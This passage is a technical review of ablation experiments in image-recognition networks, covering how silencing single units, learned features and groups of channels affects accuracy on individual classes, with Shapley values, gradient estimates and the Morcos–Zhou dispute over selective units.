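Testing U units on N images takes (U + 1) × N forward passes, including one pass per image through the intact network. For the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer and the 73,000 validation images of Places, that is about 18.8 million passes. Testing all 43,264 positions in the layer separately would take about 3.2 billion. Researchers can avoid much of this computation by storing the layer's activity before ablation and rerunning only the later layers. With zero ablation, they can also skip every image for which the unit's output was already zero.

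Gradients make it possible to estimate the effects of all the ablations together. Let s be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so that the answer is right when s is positive. If a channel has output a(p) at position p and the replacement value is r, the estimated change in s is

Δs ≈ Σ_p (r − a(p)) · ∂s/∂a(p)

One forward and one backward pass per image give these derivatives for every unit. Averaging the estimates within each class gives an approximate damage profile, measured in scores instead of accuracy. Molchanov and colleagues used a similar estimate of the squared change in loss to choose filters for pruning. On ImageNet networks, their estimate's rank correlation with a reliable estimate of the true importance was above 93 per cent. This figure is for overall loss, and the agreement for single classes could be lower.

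The gradient estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between the intact network and the ablated one. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.9 per cent against a single rival, and silencing a unit lowers s by 10. The probability falls to about 4 per cent, but the estimated fall is only one percentage point, because the probability curve is almost flat near 100 per cent. Using s instead of the probability avoids this error, but the layers between the unit and the scores are also nonlinear, so the estimate can still be wrong.

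Most measurements of these errors come from language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a fairly weak relationship between estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice as large as they should have been. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinearity in the layers after the component. They add a second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the component's output and H contains the second derivatives of the score. If this term is about as large as the original estimate, the estimate is unreliable. Applying the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent in an 8-billion-parameter model.

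A few exact ablations can also improve the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured a small sample of neurons exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In the language model Gemma-2-9B, this left 17 to 26 per cent less error than spending the same time on exact tests of the neurons with the largest estimates. *AtP* (2024) describes intervening on random subsets of the low-ranked components to check whether the gradient missed any important ones. The same check would work in an image network. A researcher could use gradients to shortlist units, then ablate everything on the shortlist and a random sample of the rest.

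### Silencing learned features

If networks store patterns in mixtures of channels, a researcher needs a way to find the right mixtures. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few "features" at a time, out of a large learned set. Each feature has a direction in the layer and a strength on each image. To ablate a feature, the researcher sets its strength to zero, rebuilds the layer's activity and runs the remaining layers. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recommends this kind of test for vision models and compares it to a geneticist's knockout experiment.

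The rebuilding step itself reduces accuracy somewhat. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features on a late layer of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With every feature left on, the rebuilt network's accuracy on ImageNet was 64.82 per cent, down from 68.25 per cent in the original. The right baseline for an ablation is therefore the rebuilt network with all its features on. The researcher can also add the autoencoder's error back to the rebuilt activity, so that the only change is the missing feature.

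Lim and colleagues then switched off the features that were most often active for each class, and accuracy fell sharply. Switching off the same number of random features, or of features common to the whole dataset, had little effect until many were switched off. The features chosen for a class clearly matter to that class, but overall accuracy does not measure how much losing them would reduce accuracy on other classes.

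*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) reports the clearest selective damage, using a ResNet-18 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Flovik suppressed the main "church" feature by shrinking the final layer's weights on the channels that contribute to it. Accuracy on churches fell almost to zero, with minimal effects on the other classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the classes shared more features and the damage spread further. Much of the selectivity on Imagenette may arise because its classes are very different from one another and the features come from the layer just before the class scores, where training has already separated the classes.

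Flovik also found a "tower" feature that was often active for both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, left churches largely unaffected and slightly improved accuracy on chain saws. Flovik suggests that the network has other evidence for churches, such as steeples and stained glass. Learned features, like single channels, can therefore respond to a class even when suppressing them does little harm to accuracy on that class.

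A feature can also respond to a single class without being needed to recognize it. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to tell 70 families of aircraft apart, and learned 8,192 features from its last stage. The images that most strongly activated one feature were all of Boeing 737s, and most showed the rear landing gear. Sharma silenced eight features like this one, either at the position where each was strongest or at all 49 positions. The score of the correct class barely moved, and no prediction changed.

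Silencing many features at once does more damage. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), zeroing the 50 features with the largest weights in a simple action classifier lowered its accuracy from 19.1 to 16.3 per cent, while zeroing 50 random features made no real difference. However, choosing features by their weights in the classifier makes some damage almost certain. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared ways to predict the effect of silencing single features in language models. Gradient estimates got the direction right far more often than predictions from such classifiers.

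None of these experiments compares the damage profiles of learned features with those of single channels in the same layer, so they do not show that features are more category-specific. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) made the nearest comparison in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, but they set features and neurons to high values instead of silencing them. About 10 to 15 per cent of each could steer the model's output towards particular concepts, and the best neurons were as strong as the features. In a sample of a quarter of each, the features could steer towards about 550 of 5,000 concepts and the neurons towards about 50. Much of that advantage may arise because an autoencoder has many more features than the layer has neurons.

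## Silencing one unit at a time: what happens to each category

Before 2018, interpretability researchers paid a lot of attention to units that respond mainly to one class, such as dogs. None of the studies that Morcos and colleagues reviewed had tested whether networks depend on such units more than on others. Morcos and colleagues found that they do not, which started a dispute about what makes a unit important.

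### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues used three networks: a fully connected one trained on MNIST handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They calculated each unit's class selectivity index, then set the unit's output to zero and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability.

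They compared the two measurements with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put the units in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If networks relied mainly on their most selective units, the correlation would be strongly positive. It was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less harm. Silencing selective channels in the ImageNet network also did no more harm than silencing unselective ones.

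Part of the CIFAR-10 correlation may come from pooling the layers. In that network, selectivity increases with depth while the harm from ablation decreases, so pooling would give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation layer by layer, early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship, and later layers of both convolutional networks showed no relationship. The result for later layers matters more because researchers usually find units for beds or dogs there.

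Other experiments by the same group suggested that networks that perform well on new images do not depend on any one unit. They trained 200 networks of identical design on CIFAR-10 and silenced more and more channels in random order. The five networks that did best on new images lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, were more fragile than networks trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might harm performance, and that explaining networks through such units "may be misleading".

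They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as wheels or stripes. This is a serious limitation, because in an experiment by Ukita that Leavitt and Morcos describe, silencing units tuned to edge orientation did more harm than silencing less tuned units.

### Scoring each class separately

Zhou and colleagues replied in the same year that measuring overall performance misses most of what a single unit does. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and Places, silenced units one at a time, and measured performance on each class separately.

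Their leading example was the bed unit, whose removal cost youth hostels 23 points and bedrooms 15 but hardly changed overall accuracy. Other units did even more damage to a single class. Without a channel that responds to waterfalls, the same network lost 50 points on the waterfall class, and fountains and hot springs suffered too. More than half of the channels in the fifth layer cost at least one class over 10 points. Yet no channel in the three layers they surveyed lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. (The worst of 365 classes will always show some loss by chance, but 50 points is a net loss of 100 images out of 200.)

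They also measured how many units a class depends on. For each class, they silenced the unit whose loss most reduced recognition of that class, then the remaining unit whose loss reduced it most further, and so on. On average, the class lost about 28 points after five units and over 40 after ten. Silencing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. Since the intact network averaged 50.6 per cent, silencing these ten units out of 256 destroyed most of its ability to recognise a typical class. The true losses may be a little smaller, because choosing units by their effect on certain images exaggerates the effect measured on those images.

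### How both findings can be true

Each Places class contributes 1/365 of overall accuracy. When the waterfall class loses 50 points, overall accuracy therefore falls by 50/365, or 0.14 points.

Silencing one hypothetical unit in the Places network lowers accuracy on one class by 40 points and leaves the others unchanged, while silencing another lowers accuracy on every class by half a point.

| Unit | Average drop | Maximum class drop |
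|---|---|---|
| Damages one class | 0.11 points | 40 points |
| Damages every class slightly | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The second unit is more than four times as important as the first by overall accuracy, but the first is 80 times as important as the second by maximum class drop. In a network with many units of both kinds, silencing the more selective units would tend to do less damage overall but more to the worst-hit class, which is the pattern Zhou and colleagues found. Morcos and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, but they averaged it over all test images, which dilutes damage to one class in the same way.

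The bed unit's average drop of 0.2 points is a net loss of about 73 points summed over all classes, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of those points. The other 363 classes lost only about 0.1 points each on average, partly because a few of them improved.

Silencing a unit can improve accuracy on one class by lowering the score of a competing class. Suppose a sofa excites the bed unit, and the intact network calls a picture of a living room a bedroom. Silencing the unit lowers the score for "bedroom" and may leave "living room" with the highest score. But this may not explain most of the gains, because Zhou and colleagues found no meaningful connection between the classes that improved and the silenced units.

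### How well selectivity predicts the damage

The signs of the published correlations are easy to misread. Morcos and colleagues measured damage as an increase in loss, so their correlation of −0.428 means that silencing more selective units did less damage. Zhou and colleagues evidently recorded a drop in accuracy as a negative change, so a 23-point drop counts as −23. Their negative correlation between selectivity and the maximum class drop therefore means that silencing more selective units did more damage to the worst-hit class. Their positive correlation between selectivity and the overall drop means that silencing more selective units did less damage overall, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues.

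Zhou and colleagues describe the relationship between selectivity and the maximum class drop as clear. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Morcos study, describe it as significant but relatively weak, with a correlation of about −0.22. Selectivity therefore accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the units' ranks. They note that some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Both descriptions are fair, because a correlation of this size shows that selectivity is related to damage to individual classes but is far too weak to identify the important units from their selectivity alone.

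The size of a unit's weights predicted the damage from silencing it more consistently. Zhou and colleagues summed the absolute values of each filter's weights (the L1 norm). Silencing units with a larger L1 norm tended to do more damage, both overall and to the worst-hit class. None of the other attributes they tested predicted greater overall damage. The L1 norm does not show which class will suffer, so it can help a researcher decide which units to test first but not how to label them.

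Zhou and colleagues' classifier for predicting the worst-hit class, which was right for 38 per cent of units, used each unit's class selectivity. They also tried two other descriptions of each unit:

- Class correlation measures how closely the unit's output follows the predicted probability of each class. It gave 38.3 per cent.
- Concept alignment measures how well the regions that excite the unit match regions that people have labelled with any of 1,198 visual concepts, such as "bed". It gave 38.7 per cent.

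Averaging the three predictions raised the figure only to 39.1 per cent, so the three descriptions probably contain much the same information. Concept alignment does well without using the scene classes. Knowing that a unit detects beds is apparently as useful for predicting the damage as knowing how strongly it responds to each kind of room.

A success rate of 39 per cent may also understate how predictable the damage is, because the classifier must pick the worst-hit class out of 365. If silencing a unit lowers accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms, a prediction of "bedroom" counts as simply wrong. Predicting the damage to every class and correlating the predictions with the measured damage would give partial credit for near misses.

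### Random directions, batch normalisation and dropout

Zhou and colleagues tested whether any ablation of this size would badly damage some class, in which case the results would have little to do with units. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activity, set one coordinate of the rotated activity to zero and rotated the result back. This removes a random mixture of all the channels instead of one channel. Without the zeroing step, the two rotations cancel and the network's accuracy stays the same.

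Removing a real unit lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, both in the fifth layer of AlexNet and in the last group of layers in ResNet18. It also lowered overall accuracy more, but that difference was tiny. The amount of damage to particular classes therefore depends on whether the direction removed is a real unit.

Random directions are a fairly weak comparison, however. In a layer of 256 channels, a random direction of length 1 has a squared component of about 1/256 along each channel. If only the bed channel is active, with an output of 10, removing a typical random direction reduces that output by about 0.04 and changes the other channels by similarly small amounts, while removing the bed channel itself reduces the output by the full 10. The control shows that single units are more specialised than random mixtures, but a well-chosen mixture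 of a few channels could be more specialised still.

The training method also affects how much damage silencing one unit does. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation after every convolutional layer. It was about as accurate as the original, but silencing single units caused smaller maximum class drops. This fits an earlier result from Morcos and colleagues, whose networks with batch normalisation had less selective channels and withstood ablation better.

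Dropout had a much larger effect. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half of the fifth-layer channels in each training step, the maximum class drops became much smaller for all units in that layer, and far fewer units matched a visual concept. Overall accuracy was 2 per cent lower. The maximum class drops in the fourth layer became larger, which may mean that some of the specialisation had moved back a layer.

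Morcos and colleagues explain that a network can protect a signal from dropout by copying it into several units. If dropout removes each unit half the time, a signal carried by three units disappears completely in only one training step out of eight.

A small maximum class drop is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the network was trained. A layer trained with dropout may carry a great deal of information about beds even if silencing single units never lowers accuracy on bedrooms. Comparisons between architectures have the same problem, since a ResNet's units may seem less specialised than an AlexNet's only because the ResNet uses batch normalisation.

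### Training networks without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos raised a different objection in 2020, which is that silencing a selective unit in a trained network cannot show whether the network had to learn one at all. They therefore penalised or rewarded selectivity during training, using this loss:

loss = −Σ_c y_c log(ŷ_c) − α · SI

Here y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, ŷ_c is the network's predicted probability for class c, and SI is the mean class selectivity index. They averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, so that deep layers with many channels would not dominate. They left out the output layer because its units have to be class-selective for the network to classify anything. A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it.

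The researchers trained 20 networks for each setting. The table gives the results for negative α, including those for the ResNets mentioned earlier.

| Network and images | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No clear change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | No change |
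| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | Fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | Fell by about 1% |

Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. With α at 5, ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25 per cent, half its normal level. Leavitt and Morcos found that most units were still active on at least 80 per cent of images at a setting where accuracy had already suffered, which suggests that the higher selectivity scores did not come from units that hardly ever respond.

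Image classifiers can do without strongly selective units, but this does not contradict the results for the bed unit. A network trained with the penalty might recognise bedrooms well from many weakly selective channels. Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, however, had learned a bed unit, and it lost 15 points on bedrooms when that unit was silenced.

The training experiment also has a weakness, because its main outcome is overall accuracy. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a penalty that reduced accuracy on one class by 40 points would lower the average by only 0.2 points, and small gains in other classes could hide the drop. A mean selectivity of 0.22 is also compatible with some highly selective units among many unselective ones. The CIFAR-10 results are stronger on both counts. With ten classes, a 40-point drop in one would lower the average by 4 points, and a mean selectivity close to zero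 is compatible with very few selective units.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, asked why networks learn selective units that seem unnecessary. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and measured selectivity after each one. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

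Ranadive and colleagues next silenced growing numbers of channels, either in order of selectivity or at random. In the early and middle layers of the fully trained networks, removing the most selective channels first did less harm than removing channels at random, but in the last group of layers it did more. This is an exception to the earlier finding that selectivity has no bearing on overall performance in later layers, though Ranadive and colleagues removed channels cumulatively, whereas Morcos and colleagues had removed them one at a time.

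Ranadive and colleagues also found that a strong penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers (α = −20) clearly reduced accuracy if it applied from the start of training. If it began any time after the first epoch, the network did almost as well as one without a penalty. They conclude that selective units in these layers are left over from a brief period when the network needed them. A mild penalty (α = −1) made little difference whenever it began, which is consistent with Leavitt and Morcos's results. However, a penalty as strong as −20 could disrupt the first epoch in ways that have little to do with selectivity. For example, it made the network predict some classes too often in the first few epochs.

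### Tests on newer networks

These results all come from convolutional networks, including AlexNet from 2012, except for some of Morcos and colleagues' work on handwritten digits. Vision transformers instead alternate between attention, which exchanges information between patches of the image, and small fully connected networks called MLP blocks, which process each patch separately. A neuron in an MLP block is the nearest equivalent of a convolutional channel, because it applies the same weights to every patch.

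Recent evidence on single neurons is suggestive but limited. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a ResNet-50 neuron that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Silencing it reduced accuracy mainly on cat classes. A vision transformer, ViT-B/16, showed a similar pattern. *ReMem* (2025) examines the most influential neurons in the upper MLP blocks of another ViT-B and suggests that single neurons, or small groups of them, specialize in particular classes. Zhou and colleagues tested every unit in a layer, but these two papers present only selected examples, so they do not show how common such neurons are.

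The cat-eye neuron probably also comes from a layer where it is easy to predict which classes silencing a neuron will affect. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* concentrates on the layer just before the class scores. Silencing a neuron there lowers the score of class k by exactly w_k × a, where a is the neuron's output and w_k is its weight for that class. If the weights are large for lynxes and tabbies and close to zero for lorries, the cat scores must fall most. A channel in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer can affect the scores only through several more layers, so no single weight is enough to identify the classes that depend on it.

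Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) estimated such effects for earlier layers too in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They used gradients to divide the winning class's score on each image among a layer's channels. A channel's share can be negative, since a very active channel may lower the class's score. In early layers of ResNet-50, channels that strongly raised the score at some positions in the image tended to lower it strongly at others. In later layers, the two effects became increasingly independent. A channel's activity alone is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a class's score, which may partly explain why selectivity predicts the damage from silencing a unit so weakly.

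Melander and colleagues then looked for sets of channels that contribute together. Silencing 2 per cent of a layer's channels, chosen in this way for the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left others largely unaffected. Across ImageNet classes, they could abolish recognition of the target class by silencing fewer channels when they chose them by contribution rather than by activity. Because they silenced channels in groups, this result does not show that any single channel is necessary.

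Another reason for the weak predictions is that other channels may be able to compensate for a silenced one. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) silenced 2,720 channels one at a time in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100. Where the loss rose noticeably, they replaced the missing output with an estimate computed from eight other channels in the same layer. The estimate reduced the loss in 84 per cent of these cases and typically reversed about two-thirds of the increase.

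They also measured each channel's task relevance, meaning how closely its output follows the margin between the correct class's score and the next highest. Among channels with similar task relevance, those that the rest of the layer could reconstruct more accurately recovered more from the replacement, though the correlation was modest (0.218). Any remaining differences in task relevance did not predict recovery (−0.004).

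Safaai and colleagues also ran a small test on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, pruning channels by various scores. In all three runs, pruning by the best score for how distinctive a channel is within its layer preserved more accuracy than pruning by the best score for task relevance. Like Morcos and colleagues, they measured performance over all classes together, so their results do not show whether removing replaceable channels also preserves accuracy on the individual classes those channels respond to.

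Selective neurons can also be unimportant in other tasks. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studies speckle, a grainy kind of noise, in a network that reconstructs images. The experiment restores the activity of the 36 neurons most selective for speckle, rather than silencing them. Restoring only these neurons did not improve the reconstruction.

The largest vision models may contain both kinds of unit from the original dispute. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) searched models with up to 5 billion parameters for "Rosetta neurons", whose responses closely match those of a neuron in an independently trained model. As models grew, these neurons became more selective, while the rest remained less selective.

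The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by 60 per cent. Dravid and colleagues did not silence neurons in the vision models, so it is still unknown whether the Rosetta neurons are the ones that particular classes depend on. If they are, a random sample of neurons from a very large model would mostly miss them, and a researcher would do better to sample the Rosetta neurons separately.

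## Silencing groups: redundancy, interaction and sufficiency

Silencing units one at a time can miss a function that two of them share. Suppose a network recognises 80 per cent of the images in a class. Without unit A it recognises 79 per cent, without unit B it also recognises 79 per cent, and without both it recognises 40 per cent. Silencing either unit alone lowers accuracy by 1 point, but silencing both lowers it by 40, which is 38 points more than the two separate losses combined. This extra loss appears only when both units are silenced, because either unit can compensate for the loss of the other.

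The Shapley value divides the credit differently. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s for sharing a group's winnings among its players. Here the units are the players and accuracy is the winnings. A unit's share is the damage from removing it, averaged over every possible order of removal:

- If A goes first, accuracy falls from 80 to 79, so A gets 1 point. Removing B then takes it from 79 to 40, so B gets 39.
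- If B goes first, B gets 1 point and A gets 39.

A's average is (1 + 39)/2 = 20 points, and so is B's. The shares add up to 40, the damage from removing both.

However, units that replace each other can have the same Shapley values as units that depend on each other. Suppose C detects beds, D detects windows, and the network needs both signals to recognise most bedrooms. Removing either unit lowers accuracy from 80 to 40 per cent, and removing both lowers it no further.

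| | A and B (replace each other) | C and D (need each other) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the first unit | 79% | 40% |
| Accuracy without the second unit | 79% | 40% |
| Accuracy without both | 40% | 40% |
| Credit from single ablation | 1 point each | 40 points each |
| Shapley value | 20 points each | 20 points each |
| Interaction | −38 points | +40 points |

The interaction in the last row is

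I = V(both) − V(first only) − V(second only) + V(neither)

where V is the accuracy with those units working. A negative value means that the units overlap in function, and a positive value means that they contribute more together than separately. A study that reports Shapley values should therefore report interactions too, at least for the most important units.

Removing a second part of a network can even repair the damage from removing the first. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* gives an example from a tiny network that plays Space Invaders. The output neuron for "no action" had an inhibitory connection to itself. Cutting that connection did more harm than cutting any other, because the neuron became overactive and the player froze. Yet silencing the whole neuron, including that connection, did almost no harm. Cutting the connection together with the input that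 excited the neuron was also harmless.

### Pairs that do more harm together

Meyes and colleagues looked for functions shared between units in their small digit network by silencing pairs of units in the first hidden layer and counting the images that the network misclassified only when both were silenced. The effect of silencing units 4 and 16 together exceeded the sum of their separate effects by more than for any other pair. With units 12 and 19 both silenced, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s that it still recognised when either one was silenced alone. Silencing two units can also improve accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains. Accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 3.14 points with unit 5 silenced and by 0.45 with unit 10 silenced, but by 5.16 with both silenced.

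They interpret the extra errors as evidence of redundancy, but units with no shared function can produce the same pattern in accuracy. Suppose the correct class scores 5 points above the next-highest class, and removing either of two units reduces that margin by 3. Neither removal alone changes the answer, but removing both reduces the margin by 6, the sum of the separate effects, and causes an error. Measuring the interaction in scores as well as in accuracy would distinguish this case from real redundancy.

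Partial contributions of this kind also occur in much larger models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) silences attention heads that favour answers from prior knowledge in models that answer questions about pictures. In Qwen-VL 7B, silencing 21 heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5 per cent of those examples silencing any one head alone did not change the answer. Silencing a single head still lowered the prior answer's score margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points. In PaliGemma 3B, the share of examples that no single head could change was 35.3 per cent, and one head accounted for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect.

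Larger disturbances may also do disproportionate harm whatever they remove. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests for this in an image-recognition network by comparing ablations with control disturbances of the same size. Removing whole groups of blocks did 3.67 to 8.44 times as much damage as the sum of the single removals, compared with 1.39 to 2.52 times for the controls. Size alone therefore does not explain the extra damage from removing groups, but it could explain most of the extra damage from removing pairs. Blocks are much larger than units, but the result is a reason for caution about experiments that remove pairs of units without such a control.

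In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) tested larger random groups instead of pairs. They used a network with three convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers, trained separately on handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. Removing small fractions of a layer barely changed accuracy, so they removed a random half, 100 times for each layer. Accuracy fell most for the digit 7 and least for 3. They suggest that the network either uses less of its capacity for 3 or represents it more redundantly.

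The spread of accuracy across the 100 draws might help distinguish between the explanations, which the average cannot do. If a digit depends on one unit, silencing a random half of the layer should make accuracy on that digit collapse in about 50 draws. If either of two copies of the unit is enough, accuracy should collapse only when both are silenced, which happens in about 25 draws.

### Removing a group and keeping only the group

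Bau and colleagues tested whether a group is necessary and whether it is sufficient. They silenced each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places, and ranked the channels by how much this impaired recognition of each class. The four most important for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then silenced either the top 20 channels or the other 492. They ranked the channels on training images and measured the damage on held-out ones, so chance features of the test images could not affect which channels they chose.

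| Channels silenced | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two columns use different scores. The first is for a balanced two-way test, in which a network that labelled everything a ski resort would get 50 per cent. The intact network scored 31.4 points above chance, compared with 3.5 without the top 20 channels and 27.7 with only those channels. Removing just four channels did much of the damage, lowering the score to 64.0 per cent. The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing each class's top 20 channels left an average score of 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 reduced the score by an average of only 3.6 per cent.

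Adding the "keep only" test separates cases that removal alone would leave together:

| Without the group | With only the group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The class fails | The class survives | The group carries most of what the network uses |
| The class fails | The class fails | The network also needs other units |
| The class survives | The class survives | Other units can replace the group |
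| The class survives | The class fails | The group contributes little or only part of the signal |

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found two of these patterns in the same fully connected network, trained on CIFAR-10. In the third hidden layer, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 destroyed classification, while removing all the others made almost no difference. In the fourth layer, 100 neurons were sufficient for full accuracy but not necessary, because destroying accuracy required removing about 250.

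Passing the "keep only" test is stronger evidence than failing it. Silencing 492 of 512 channels creates activity unlike anything in training, so a class may fail because later layers receive unfamiliar input, even if the remaining channels carry enough information. The ski-resort class passed despite this. However, the test covers only one layer, and the 20 channels kept there depend on what earlier layers compute. They are sufficient to carry the ski-resort signal through that layer, but not to recognise ski resorts on their own.

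### Greedy search and ranked removal

A researcher cannot test every group, because a layer of 256 channels contains 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten. In studies of face recognition, researchers often choose groups by how much silencing units harms performance on each task, or by how units respond to a fixed set of images called a localiser. Other studies use greedy search, ranked removal, Shapley estimates or clustering.

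Zhou and colleagues used greedy search to find the ten units a scene class depends on most. The researcher tests every remaining channel again after each removal, so choosing ten channels from 256 takes 2,515 ablations, each on a full set of test images. The search finds a redundant pair, such as A and B, only after removing one of them. Once A is removed, B's effect rises from 1 point to 39, but if ten other units each have an effect of 2 points, a search that stops at ten will never reach A. Three copies of a signal are even harder to find, because the damage appears only when the last copy is removed.

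Ranked removal takes less computation. The researcher ranks the units, removes them in that order and plots accuracy as the removed group grows. If the ranking uses responses, it needs only one pass through the images, and removing 256 channels ten at a time then takes 26 ablations. Amjad and colleagues prefer this to ablating single units because many networks have so many spare units that losing one hardly matters.

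Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons by mutual information with the class, and by how far a neuron's outputs for one class differ from its outputs in general. When they ranked all layers together, the neurons with the least information were mostly in the first layer. Removing them deprived later layers of general features, so it often did more harm than removing neurons at random. Within a single layer, removing informative neurons generally did more harm than removing uninformative ones. This supports the suspicion that analysing all layers together contributed to the negative correlation Morcos and colleagues found. It is less clear whether the same holds in convolutional networks, since Amjad and colleagues tested only fully connected ones and found weaker relationships when the networks used batch normalisation.

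Rankings based on responses and rankings based on single ablation miss different units. If two identical neurons are informative, a response ranking puts both near the top, but single ablation may find neither. Amjad and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an image belongs to class 1 if exactly one of two neurons is active and to class 2 otherwise. Each neuron can be active equally often for both classes, which puts it at the bottom of a response ranking. But if the network relies on the pair, silencing either neuron reduces accuracy to chance.

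### Shapley estimates

For more than two units, the Shapley value of unit i is the average of V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) over all orderings, where S is the set of units that come before i. Calculating it exactly for n units requires measuring the accuracy of 2ⁿ subnetworks, so researchers sample random orderings instead.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used mean ablation to estimate values for all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Two shortcuts each cut the work roughly tenfold. First, they stopped removing filters once accuracy was negligible, because further removals could do little more damage. Second, they kept upper and lower bounds on each filter's value and continued sampling only the filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. In a smaller network, most filters then needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000.

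Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing 20 cut it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters changed nothing. Many of the 100 highest-valued filters were in early layers, as expected from a search for overall importance.

To find filters for one class, Ghorbani and Zou used that class's accuracy as V and excluded the 20 per cent of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the 40 highest-ranked remaining filters sharply reduced recognition of the target class (carousels, zebras, police vans or dumbbells) without affecting overall accuracy. Removing ten filters reduced accuracy on carousels to 20 per cent, and removing 20 reduced it to 8 per cent. When a gradient-based method chose the same numbers of filters, accuracy was 64 and 40 per cent. One critical zebra filter responded to diagonal stripes, and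 one critical dumbbell filter to people with visible arms.

These results are good evidence that the filters matter to their classes, but weaker evidence that they matter to nothing else. Excluding the generally important filters helped to protect overall accuracy, but overall accuracy could stay high even if the network could no longer recognize a few other kinds of striped objects. A damage profile would reveal such losses. Shapley values make this profile easy to obtain, because a unit's value for average accuracy is the average of its values for the separate classes. A researcher who records every class's accuracy after each removal can calculate all these values from the same runs.

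Neuroscientists developed a lesion-based version called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies it to patients, with 150 brain areas as the players. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied it to artificial networks, including digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons. When they trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the top 40 neurons reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 did not reduce it. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 left accuracy at 50 per cent. The penalty therefore made the network rely on fewer neurons, many of which helped classify several digits.

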